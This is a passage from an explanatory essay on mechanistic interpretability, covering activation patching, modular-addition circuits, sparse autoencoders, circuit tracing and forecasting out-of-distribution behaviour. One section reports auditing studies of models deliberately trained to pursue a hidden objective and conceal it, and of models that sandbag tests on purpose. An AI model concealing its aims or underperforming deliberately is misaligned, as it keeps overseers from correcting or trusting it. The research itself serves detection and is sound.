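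The criterion that similar models should have similar explanations faces a further difficulty. A network that uses only colour and one that uses only softness can make the same predictions on fruit from the trader's first orchard. If she measures similarity by those predictions, the criterion requires similar explanations, and a faithful method would fail it by naming colour for one network and softness for the other. Schuster and Boge allow similarity measures that take a model's architecture into account. But the two networks could have the same architecture and differ only in their weights, so the trader would need to know something about how each one works before she could apply the criterion.

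## What do accounts of internal mechanisms show?

The trader could look inside a network to find out whether it relies on colour or softness. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this by identifying the internal components that produce a prediction and working out what each one computes. It is hard to show that such an account is correct, and experts have disagreed even about networks with 128 neurons.

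### Exchanging activations between inputs

An activation is the value a component produces for a particular input. In activation patching, researchers record an activation from one input and insert it while the network processes another. The trader can do this by hand. Her network rejects a fruit of colour 9 and softness 4, because the sum neuron gives 3, the redness neuron gives 1, and 3 − 3 × 1 − 1 = −1. It accepts a fruit of colour 8 and softness 4.

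1. She runs the network on the accepted fruit and records 2 for the sum neuron and 0 for the redness neuron.
2. She runs it on the rejected fruit, but replaces the redness neuron's 1 with the recorded 0. The total becomes 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, and the network accepts the fruit.
3. She restores the redness neuron and replaces the sum neuron's 3 with the recorded 2. The total becomes 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, and the network still rejects the fruit.

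The redness neuron therefore accounts for the difference between these two fruits. If she had compared the rejected fruit with one of colour 9 and softness 6, she would have found that the sum neuron accounts for the difference. The redness neuron gives 1 for both of those fruits, so exchanging its value changes nothing, while exchanging the sum neuron's value turns the rejection into an acceptance. Which neuron she identifies depends on the pair of inputs she chooses.

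The method works the same way in larger networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) applied it to a network that classifies sounds. While the network processed the sound of rain, they replaced an activation in its first block with one the block had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's classification changed. The same replacement in the second or third block also changed the classification.

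Ablation is a cruder test, in which researchers replace a component's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. If the activation is always near 50, setting it to zero puts the network in a state that never occurs in use, and researchers may learn little about the component's normal role from the resulting damage.

These tests show which components matter, but not what they compute. To test an account of the computation, researchers write a simple causal model with named steps, match each step to a component of the network, make the same exchange in both, and compare the outputs. If the outputs agree, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. The trader's simple model might add colour and softness and then subtract a penalty for redness. Suppose she replaces the penalty for the fruit of colour 9 and softness 4 with the penalty for a fruit of colour 6, which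 is zero. The simple model now accepts the fruit, and so does her network when she makes the matching change to the redness neuron.

Her network's twin makes the same predictions with a base neuron and a greenness neuron, but it fails this test. If she sets its greenness neuron to the value for colour 6, the total is 6 − 6 − 7 = −7, and the twin rejects the fruit.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges on which the network and the simple model agree. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports values of around 85 per cent for the language model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task.

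Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that even a successful exchange can mislead. Their example is a tiny network that copies its input. For an input *x*, its three inner values are *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is twice the second value plus the third. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher raises the first two values by the same amount until they sum to 5, as they would for an input of 5. The inner values become 3, 2 and 1, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The exchange works perfectly, even though the output doesn't depend on the first value and the second is always 0 in normal use.

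Wu, Geiger and colleagues reply that this is a fact about how networks store information, not an illusion. They show that the test Makelov and colleagues used to detect illusions would also reject the third value, which plainly carries the input. This is a good objection to the test, but the example still shows that a researcher can control an output through components that the network does not normally use to produce it.

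### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known case of a fully described mechanism comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds *a* and *b* as follows.

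1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. The number *a* goes to the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. It combines the two points using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. This gives the point for *a* + *b*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which equals 1 for the right answer and less for any other.
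4. It does this for several frequencies, adds up the cosines and picks the answer with the highest total.

The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would barely separate some wrong answers from the right one. With frequency 14 alone, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, and the right answer scores 5.

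Nanda and colleagues supported this account with ablations. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with the formulas they had fitted to them, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose by only 3 per cent. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network's performance much worse. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent, which suggests that the network did not depend on some other method.

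Nanda and colleagues then used the account to explain the network's delayed generalisation, which researchers call grokking. The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the other pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier versions of the network performed with only the five frequencies, and how badly without them.

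The network memorised its training data during the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes the circular mechanism grew, although the test error stayed high. The memorised part then faded and the test error fell. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seems to have caused this change, because the circular mechanism needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without this penalty or some other regularisation, the networks did not generalise.

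Internal measurements revealed progress that the test error did not. But Nanda and colleagues could make those measurements only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they could not predict when the test error would improve.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later found that some networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and that some do both. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. In their account, each neuron responds to a set of related answers, and neurons with different frequencies together narrow the set to one. Whether two networks use the same mechanism can therefore depend on how detailed the description is.

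An account of a network's mechanism can also depend on the mathematics researchers use to analyse it. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number had seemed to use a messier method than networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent messiness to analysing them with tools suited to addition. When analysed with tools suited to multiplication, the networks turn out to convert multiplication into addition, much as logarithms do.

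### Two accounts of the same network

There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call a system like this a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two shuffles and identify the single shuffle that combines them. They concluded that the networks use a generalised form of the circle method. Each shuffle corresponds to a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and compares the product with every possible answer.

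The evidence looked strong. In the main network, two patterns that the account predicts explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the neurons' activity corresponding to the larger matrix product, the network did worse than guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that rule out sets of answers, called cosets, and no sign of matrix multiplication apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. For example, a neuron might respond to whether card 1 ends up in place 5. Each of the two shuffles contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the contributions cancel exactly when the combined shuffle puts card 1 in place 5. If the neuron is active, every answer with card 1 in place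 5 is wrong. There are 25 such facts about cards and places, and together they identify the answer.

Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. If cancellation matters, reversing the sign of both contributions should not reduce accuracy, but reversing only one should sharply reduce it. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when both were reversed and fell to 0 when only one was. They also changed the neurons to treat negative totals as positive, and the loss fell. The coset account explains this improvement, because an ordinary neuron discards negative totals that carry information, while the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

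Most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts. Stander and colleagues proved that counting the cosets that two shuffles share can produce scores correlated with those from the matrix method. The ablations by Chughtai and colleagues had shown that certain activity was necessary, but two quite different descriptions fitted that activity.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies a stricter test, using the method of compact proofs introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Trying every input establishes a small network's accuracy, but someone who understands how the network works should be able to guarantee a high accuracy with less computation.

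Suppose the trained weights of the trader's network differ slightly from the round numbers used so far, and she can show that this changes no total by more than 0.5. If the round-number network gives a fruit a total of at least 1 or at most −1, the real network must make the same prediction. The round-number network gives a total of exactly 0 to only 10 of the 121 possible fruits, so she knows the real network's predictions for the other 111 without running it.

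Wu and colleagues did the same for networks that combine shuffles.

1. They used the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. They calculated how far the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong answer's score in the idealised version.
3. They calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. They counted the pairs of shuffles for which the lead in step 2 was larger than the possible difference in step 3. The real network must get all of these right.

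A false explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because it would make the idealised network differ greatly from the real one, and few pairs would pass.

Their own explanation combined the two earlier ones. They found that the matrices move a small set of points the way the shuffles move the cards. An idealised network's score for a candidate therefore depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, so one calculation covers all 14,400 pairs of shuffles.

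Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Trying every pair took 2.2 seconds per network and showed an accuracy of 100 per cent. The coset account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. Their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average guarantee of 50.4 per cent, with guarantees near 100 per cent for roughly half the networks and of 0 for the others. They inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not work as their explanation described, although all of them had the features that the two earlier teams had reported.

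A guarantee of 0 per cent does not refute the coset account, because the account leaves some details open, such as how strongly a neuron responds when the contributions do not cancel, and the proof has to assume the worst about each. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Their other result does more to weaken the experimental support for the coset account. They repeated the tests of Stander and colleagues on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and the results pointed in the same direction. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts, though they claimed only a step towards this.

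For trust, such a proof has an advantage over a held-out test because it covers every possible input. But these proofs become difficult as networks grow. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that a tighter guarantee generally needs a longer proof. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and found that small unexplained differences add up as they pass through the network. In 2026 researchers still wrote these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the main obstacle to using them on larger models.

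### Dictionaries and graphs for language models

In language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. For example, two neurons could store three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, but if only one is present at a time, the pair of values still identifies it.

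A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions. It takes a list of activations **x** and computes a much longer list of features **h**, then rebuilds the activations from them:

**h** = ReLU(*W***x** + **b**), **x̂** = *V***h** + **c**.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, **b** and **c** to reduce

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* Σ|*hᵢ*|.

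The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then label each feature, for example "Texas", based on the texts that activate it most strongly. The full set of features is often called a dictionary, and Cirillo and colleagues warn that it is not guaranteed to contain the concept someone is looking for.

Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace how features influence one another, and describe them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replace part of each layer with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder and learns to imitate what that part computes. For a single prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the score of the next word. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, a free version of the tool, also lists "error nodes",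 which represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which contributed to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They made this change in the original model, so the result is better evidence than the graph alone.

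The graphs explain only part of the model's behaviour. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, reports that even with the largest transcoder, the replacement model chose the same next word as the original for only 50 per cent of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples were successes. The graphs also do not explain the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took. A developer can use a good graph to understand one answer, but a feature's absence from the graph is weak evidence that the model did not use the concept.

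### Different runs, different explanations

If a dictionary listed the concepts a model really uses, training it again should produce much the same list. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training dictionaries on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and changing only the random starting weights. With 131,000 features in each dictionary, only about 30 per cent were shared. Older types of autoencoder gave more stable results.

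Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of its concepts. Two dictionaries could each contain genuine features from a larger set, so low overlap between them does not show that the features are meaningless. But an auditor who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary might find one in another.

Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether dictionaries were useful in practice by trying to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted directly to the activations, worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests missing from its training data. Classifiers that used a few dictionary features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

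The main reply is that this task suited the probe. Fitting a probe requires knowing what to look for and having labelled examples of it, whereas a dictionary may suggest something nobody had thought of. Smith and colleagues themselves expected dictionaries to remain useful for exploration. This defence is reasonable, but it makes a dictionary a source of hypotheses that still need testing in other ways.

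Circuits vary between runs too. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for some very small networks and found that several different circuits could meet the usual standards at once. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the same problem in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. The researchers searched for circuits with an automatic method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal does most damage. They ran it on four groups of words, from common to rare, and on a mixed sample, three times each in five models.

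The resulting 75 circuits differed, and those for rare words were larger, as if the models copied rare words differently. But a circuit found with rare words generally worked for common ones too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. If two connections can do the same job, the search may keep either one, depending on small differences in the data. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits were different samples of one mechanism. Their tests could have missed very small differences, but did detect two mechanisms in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two.

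This is partly good news for mechanistic interpretability, because the computation was more stable than the diagrams of it. But it means that a single diagram cannot show that a model lacks another route to the same behaviour. Tests can also overstate a circuit's accuracy, because many researchers keep every outgoing connection of the components they selected, not just the connections found by the search. In this study, that practice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

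Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath defend the field by comparing it to biology in an essay on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring attribution graphs. They say that models, like organisms, have mechanisms that nobody designed, so studying them is more like natural science than engineering. Biologists can learn how a drug works without a perfect diagram of a cell. The comparison justifies continuing with imperfect tools, but researchers still have to check that acting on a plausible mechanism has the expected result, as the heart-rhythm drugs showed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is still unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural testing misses.

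### Searching for a planted flaw

A blind audit, in which one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it, measures this more directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the mistakes of reward models, which score answers during training. They invented the mistakes, which included a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and also trained the model not to reveal its aim.

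Three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective. All three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and studied the model's behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that wider access helps, but not how much of the help came from looking inside the model. Only one team had restricted access, so chance or skill could also explain part of the difference.

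The AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Jordan Taylor and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. A second team had access to the models' internals but could not reliably tell which ones were underperforming on purpose. Training on a single correct demonstration restored those models' hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which made them look suspicious.

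*AuditBench* (2026) makes a larger comparison, using 56 language models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and examined the replies, especially those that used another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not help the agent reach the right conclusion. This may be partly because the agent interpreted the evidence poorly, and a human specialist might have done better.

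Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to expose than those that had learned it from example conversations. Marks and colleagues relied partly on invented documents, so their teams may have faced one of the easier cases. All these flaws were planted on purpose, and nobody knows how closely they resemble flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training.

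## Can internals predict behaviour on unseen inputs?

Finding a planted flaw is useful practice, but anyone relying on a model needs to know how it will behave on untried inputs. Researchers can test an interpretation by using it to predict that behaviour and then running the model. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to count as a way of evaluating it.

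Suppose two networks score equally on fruit from the trader's first orchard, but one relies on colour and the other on softness. If she could examine their internals and correctly predict which one will fail on fruit that stays green when ripe, she would have a reason for trust that she cannot get from test scores. An experiment with brackets approximates this situation.

### Two rules for brackets

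In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fitted the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to pair with an earlier opening bracket.

The difference shows in a running total that starts at zero, rises by 1 for each opening bracket and falls by 1 for each closing one. The counting rule accepts the string if the total ends at zero, and the nesting rule also requires that the total never falls below zero.

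| String | Running total | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 | accept | accept |
| `())())` | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | reject | reject |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | accept | reject |

The training data contained only strings on which the rules agree, like those in the top two rows. The researchers reserved strings like `())(()` for the out-of-distribution test. They varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the strength of weight decay, and trained 15 models with each combination. These 15 differed only in their starting weights and the order of the examples. Every model was right on at least 99 per cent of ordinary strings it had not seen.

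The models behaved differently on the disputed strings. Sixty-six accepted every one, as the counting rule implies, while 28 rejected at least 90 per cent, close to the 100 per cent that the nesting rule implies. Another 18, all with a single layer and no weight decay, accepted the disputed strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. They could not have used this test on ordinary strings, because they would have accepted about half of the strings they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the test was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on ordinary strings. If so, even a perfect account of how these 18 models handle ordinary strings would have led to a wrong forecast for the disputed ones.

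### Forecasting the rule from attention

Attention heads move information between positions in a transformer. For each position, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that position and the earlier ones, and takes the most information from those with the most weight. The bracket models produced their classification at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers recorded the weights each head assigned from that marker.

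Li and colleagues called a bracket a violation if the running total after it is below zero. In `())(()`, only the third bracket is a violation. A model that only counts brackets has no obvious use for this information, so a head that tracks violations suggests that the model uses the nesting rule. They called a head hierarchical if its weights cleanly separated violations from other brackets in at least 80 per cent of the ordinary strings that contained both.

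Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise give more weight to the other brackets. In `())(()`, only the third bracket is a violation, so a violation-detecting head gives it the most weight, while a sign-matching head gives more weight to the other five.

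The heads helped predict the models' behaviour. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the disputed strings. But only 68 per cent of the models that rejected most of these strings had such a head, so the forecast missed the rest.

The researchers also compared this forecast with one based only on how each model was built and trained. They scored both forecasts by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind.

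| Basis for the forecast | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers and heads, and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who had tested many models with the same settings would therefore learn more from those records than from the heads. The heads were useful when the settings were new and the records were almost no help. Even then, a forecast based on the heads would rank about a quarter of such pairs wrongly.

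Anyone who knows both rules could settle the question much faster by giving the model `())(()`. The experiment is valuable because it tests the method where the answer is known, so that people might use it where they cannot construct or label the inputs that would distinguish the rules. But Li and colleagues already knew the two rules when they searched for heads that track violations. Someone who had never thought of the nesting rule would have had no reason to look for those heads.

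### Disabling the heads

To test whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict, the researchers made every head spread its weight evenly over all the preceding symbols. Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the disputed strings, as expected if those heads help to apply the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more, so the presence of these heads predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule even though the heads themselves hindered it from doing so. Disabling one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

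This surprising result depends on how the researchers sorted the heads. They found it when they classified heads by their behaviour on the disputed strings, where a quarter of the heads that match signs on ordinary strings favour violations instead. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, as a forecaster would have to, disabling either type tended to make models follow the nesting rule less. The heads used for the actual forecasts therefore look more like causes of the models' behaviour than the main result suggests.

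The ablations lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 points on average, but they often changed behaviour on the disputed strings a great deal. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components may replace a disabled head on ordinary strings but fail on unusual ones. Most ablation tests in circuit research use ordinary data, so researchers who disable a component, see no damage and conclude that it is unimportant could be badly wrong about what it does on other inputs.

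### Turning statements into questions

The researchers repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. In training, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" became "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can produce this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because here they are the same word. The two auxiliaries differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and moving the main clause's gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

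All 79 models were perfect on ordinary sentences. In 59 of them, at least one early head consistently gave a substantial share of its weight to the main auxiliary just before the question began. Of these 59 models, 76 per cent mostly followed the main-clause rule on the disputed sentences, compared with 40 per cent of the other 20.

The forecast was only slightly better than a simple baseline. Since 53 of the 79 models followed the main-clause rule, predicting that rule for every model would have been right 67 per cent of the time. Using the heads raised this to 72 per cent. Disabling the heads here changed behaviour on the disputed sentences by less than a percentage point on average, and the researchers describe the reversal in the bracket models as "a proof of existence", not a general rule.

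### Checking a known mechanism on a new input

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which of a language model's answers were wrong on unusual inputs. Working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they took mechanisms that earlier research had identified and checked whether the model was still using them.

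One task was to name the person who appears only once in a passage. If Alice and Bob are working at a school and Bob decides to give someone a book, the answer is Alice. Earlier work had found that models store whether that name came first or second. The researchers used this fact in a method called counterfactual simulation:

1. They collect passages that the model answers correctly, and locate the activations that store the position by exchanging activations between pairs of passages.
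2. They run the model on a new passage and record the same activations.
3. They insert the recorded activations into several of the old passages. If the right name came first in the new passage, the model should now answer each old passage with the name that came first there.
4. The share of old passages for which this happens is the score. A low score suggests that the model did not compute the position properly and that its answer to the new passage is wrong.

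Their second method, value probing, takes less computation. They train a linear classifier on the same activations to tell "first" from "second" in ordinary passages, then measure its confidence on a new one. If it gives "first" a probability of 0.99, the model has probably stored a clear value, whereas at 0.55 the activations lie between the two values and the answer is more doubtful. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

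Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence (the probability it gave to its answer) and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. For each of five tasks, they changed the inputs in two ways while keeping the task itself the same. The table shows how well two of the methods ranked right answers above wrong ones under one of these changes per task. The confidence figure is the best of several versions.

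| Task | Change to the input | AUC, model's confidence | AUC, counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person mentioned once | Chinese poets' names instead of American names | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Say whether a price is within a range | Another currency | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Name the country a city is in | Worked examples that use only cities in Suriname | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | An extra option that falsely states that A is correct | 0.770 | 0.810 |
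| Obey an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter | A reworded question | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation worked best for 8 of the 10 changes, and it improved the average AUC by 13.84 per cent over the earlier methods. Value probing was usually weaker, with an AUC of only 0.611 for the Chinese names.

The price task shows how results on ordinary inputs can mislead. On ordinary prices, a probe trained on the activations at the end of the prompt did better than counterfactual simulation, scoring 0.955 against 0.907. When the currency changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while the simulation's fell only to 0.856. The probe had apparently learned signs of error specific to the original prompts, much as the pneumonia networks had learned the hospitals' markers.

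Counterfactual simulation requires an account of how the model does the task. For the exam questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra, the researchers knew only how the model picks an option from a list, and on ordinary questions the model's own confidence was a slightly better guide than the method. The method also cannot detect when a mechanism is unsuitable for new cases. If the trader's network relies on colour, it will compute the colour of a green, ripe fruit as usual, so the method would give the fruit a high score and its prediction would be wrong.

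Both methods also require running the model on the new input. They can flag a doubtful answer before anyone acts on it, but a buyer cannot use them to predict in advance how the model will behave in a new setting. The forecasts in the bracket study made this kind of prediction using only ordinary strings.

### Does a predictor have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour, but Li and colleagues found heads that signalled a rule without helping to apply it. These findings can both be right because the two studies made different comparisons.

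The bracket study compared different models. A training run that leads to the nesting rule may also leave behind a head that tracks nesting, so the head is a sign of the rule even if it does nothing useful. Li and colleagues point to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers although nobody thinks the hair causes the tolerance. The language-model study compared different inputs to one model. The model has the same components for every input, so a researcher can learn only from what those components compute for a particular input, and a component the model ignores is unlikely to show whether the answer is right.

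A feature can also influence a model's behaviour but predict it poorly. Huang and colleagues found activations in early layers that strongly affected the output but were poor predictors of whether it was correct. They suspect that the model computes these values easily whether or not it makes a mistake later. For example, a model might always identify the city in a question and still give the wrong country.

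To decide whether to use a model, a good predictor of its behaviour is enough, even if it does not cause that behaviour. Li and colleagues openly adopt this instrumentalist view of explanation. But a predictor that is not a cause is reliable only as long as whatever links it to the behaviour stays in place. Establishing that link took hundreds of similar models with known behaviour, and nobody has hundreds of versions of a leading language model to compare.

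A causal account may require studying only one model. Gao and colleagues found the circuit their sparse model uses for nested lists, predicted from it that long lists would cause mistakes, and then confirmed the prediction. Causes also matter for repairing a model, because a developer who strengthened a sign-matching head to improve nesting would probably make nesting worse.

### Explanations that fail on new inputs

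An explanation is a generalisation from the inputs that researchers examined. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training texts describe only male doctors and mention no other men. A neuron that responds to all of these doctors could represent "doctor" or "male". Only the first reading suggests that the model infers gender from a profession. Both readings fit every training text, just as "green" and "grue" both fit every emerald examined so far. To tell them apart, researchers would need a sentence about a man who is not a doctor or a doctor who is not a man.

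*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) showed that this happens with a common way of studying networks. Researchers often reduce a model's activations to a few dimensions, study the simplified version and assume that their conclusions apply to the original. Friedman and colleagues built working versions of these simplified models and compared them with the originals on new kinds of input.

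In one study, researchers used small transformers that predict the right closing bracket in correctly nested strings with 20 types of bracket. An attention head sets its weights by comparing vectors for different positions, and the researchers simplified the model by reducing these vectors to as few as four dimensions. On patterns of opening and closing brackets like those in training, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

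Another simplification had the opposite fault and would have made the original model look more reliable than it was. The researchers replaced each set of attention weights with a single choice, so that the head used only the position with the highest weight. This version matched the original closely except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better. The researchers found similar gaps between the original and simplified versions of larger models trained to predict Java code, when they tested them on other programming languages. They suggest that the gaps are larger when a task requires using one piece of information exactly, as matching brackets does.

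A short theorem shows how quickly such an explanation can fail. Pan Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, compares predictions made from an explanation with those of a ground-truth model. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- No single prediction can have a loss greater than some number *B*.
- On the original data, the average losses of the explanation and the ground-truth model differ by at most *ε*₀.
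- There is some group of cases on which the explanation's average loss is higher by at least *δ*.

Now suppose that a share *λ* of new cases comes from that group and the rest come from the original source. The explanation's average loss then exceeds that of the ground-truth model by at least

*λδ* − *ε*₀.

The proof is that the new excess loss is a weighted average of the old excess loss, with weight 1 − *λ*, and the excess loss in the group, with weight *λ*. The old excess loss is at least −*ε*₀, and the group's is at least *δ*.

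Suppose a formula that explains the trader's network gets every fruit of one rare variety wrong and all other fruit right. If the variety makes up 1 per cent of her supply, the formula is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. If a fifth of her deliveries then come from a grower who sells only that variety, *λ* is 0.2, *δ* is 1 and *ε*₀ is 0.01, so the formula must be wrong at least 19 per cent of the time, and the exact figure is 20.8 per cent.

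The theorem's weak assumptions let it apply widely but limit what it shows. A damaging shift exists for any explanation with such a group of errors, but that shift may be unlikely. The group must already occur in the original data, so the theorem does not cover new kinds of fruit. Li describes the ground-truth model as unchanged by the shift, but the theorem allows that model's loss to change by as much as *λB*. The errors in the theorem are also errors about the world, not disagreements with a network. The trader can use the same argument to test faithfulness by treating the network's predictions as the true labels.

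Li's remedy is to combine many good explanations into one. This may reduce the errors, but the combination is also an explanation, so the theorem applies to it if it is still wrong about some group of cases.

### Repairing a dictionary

Dictionaries of features can fail on new text as well. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat data to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to changes in the directions in which a model's activations vary most. A dictionary learns these directions from ordinary text, and they may differ on other text.

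Suppose the dictionary contains only one direction, and the activations for ordinary text all lie along it. If the activations for financial reports lie along a line at 30 degrees to that direction, the dictionary misses sin²(30°), or 25 per cent, of their squared length.

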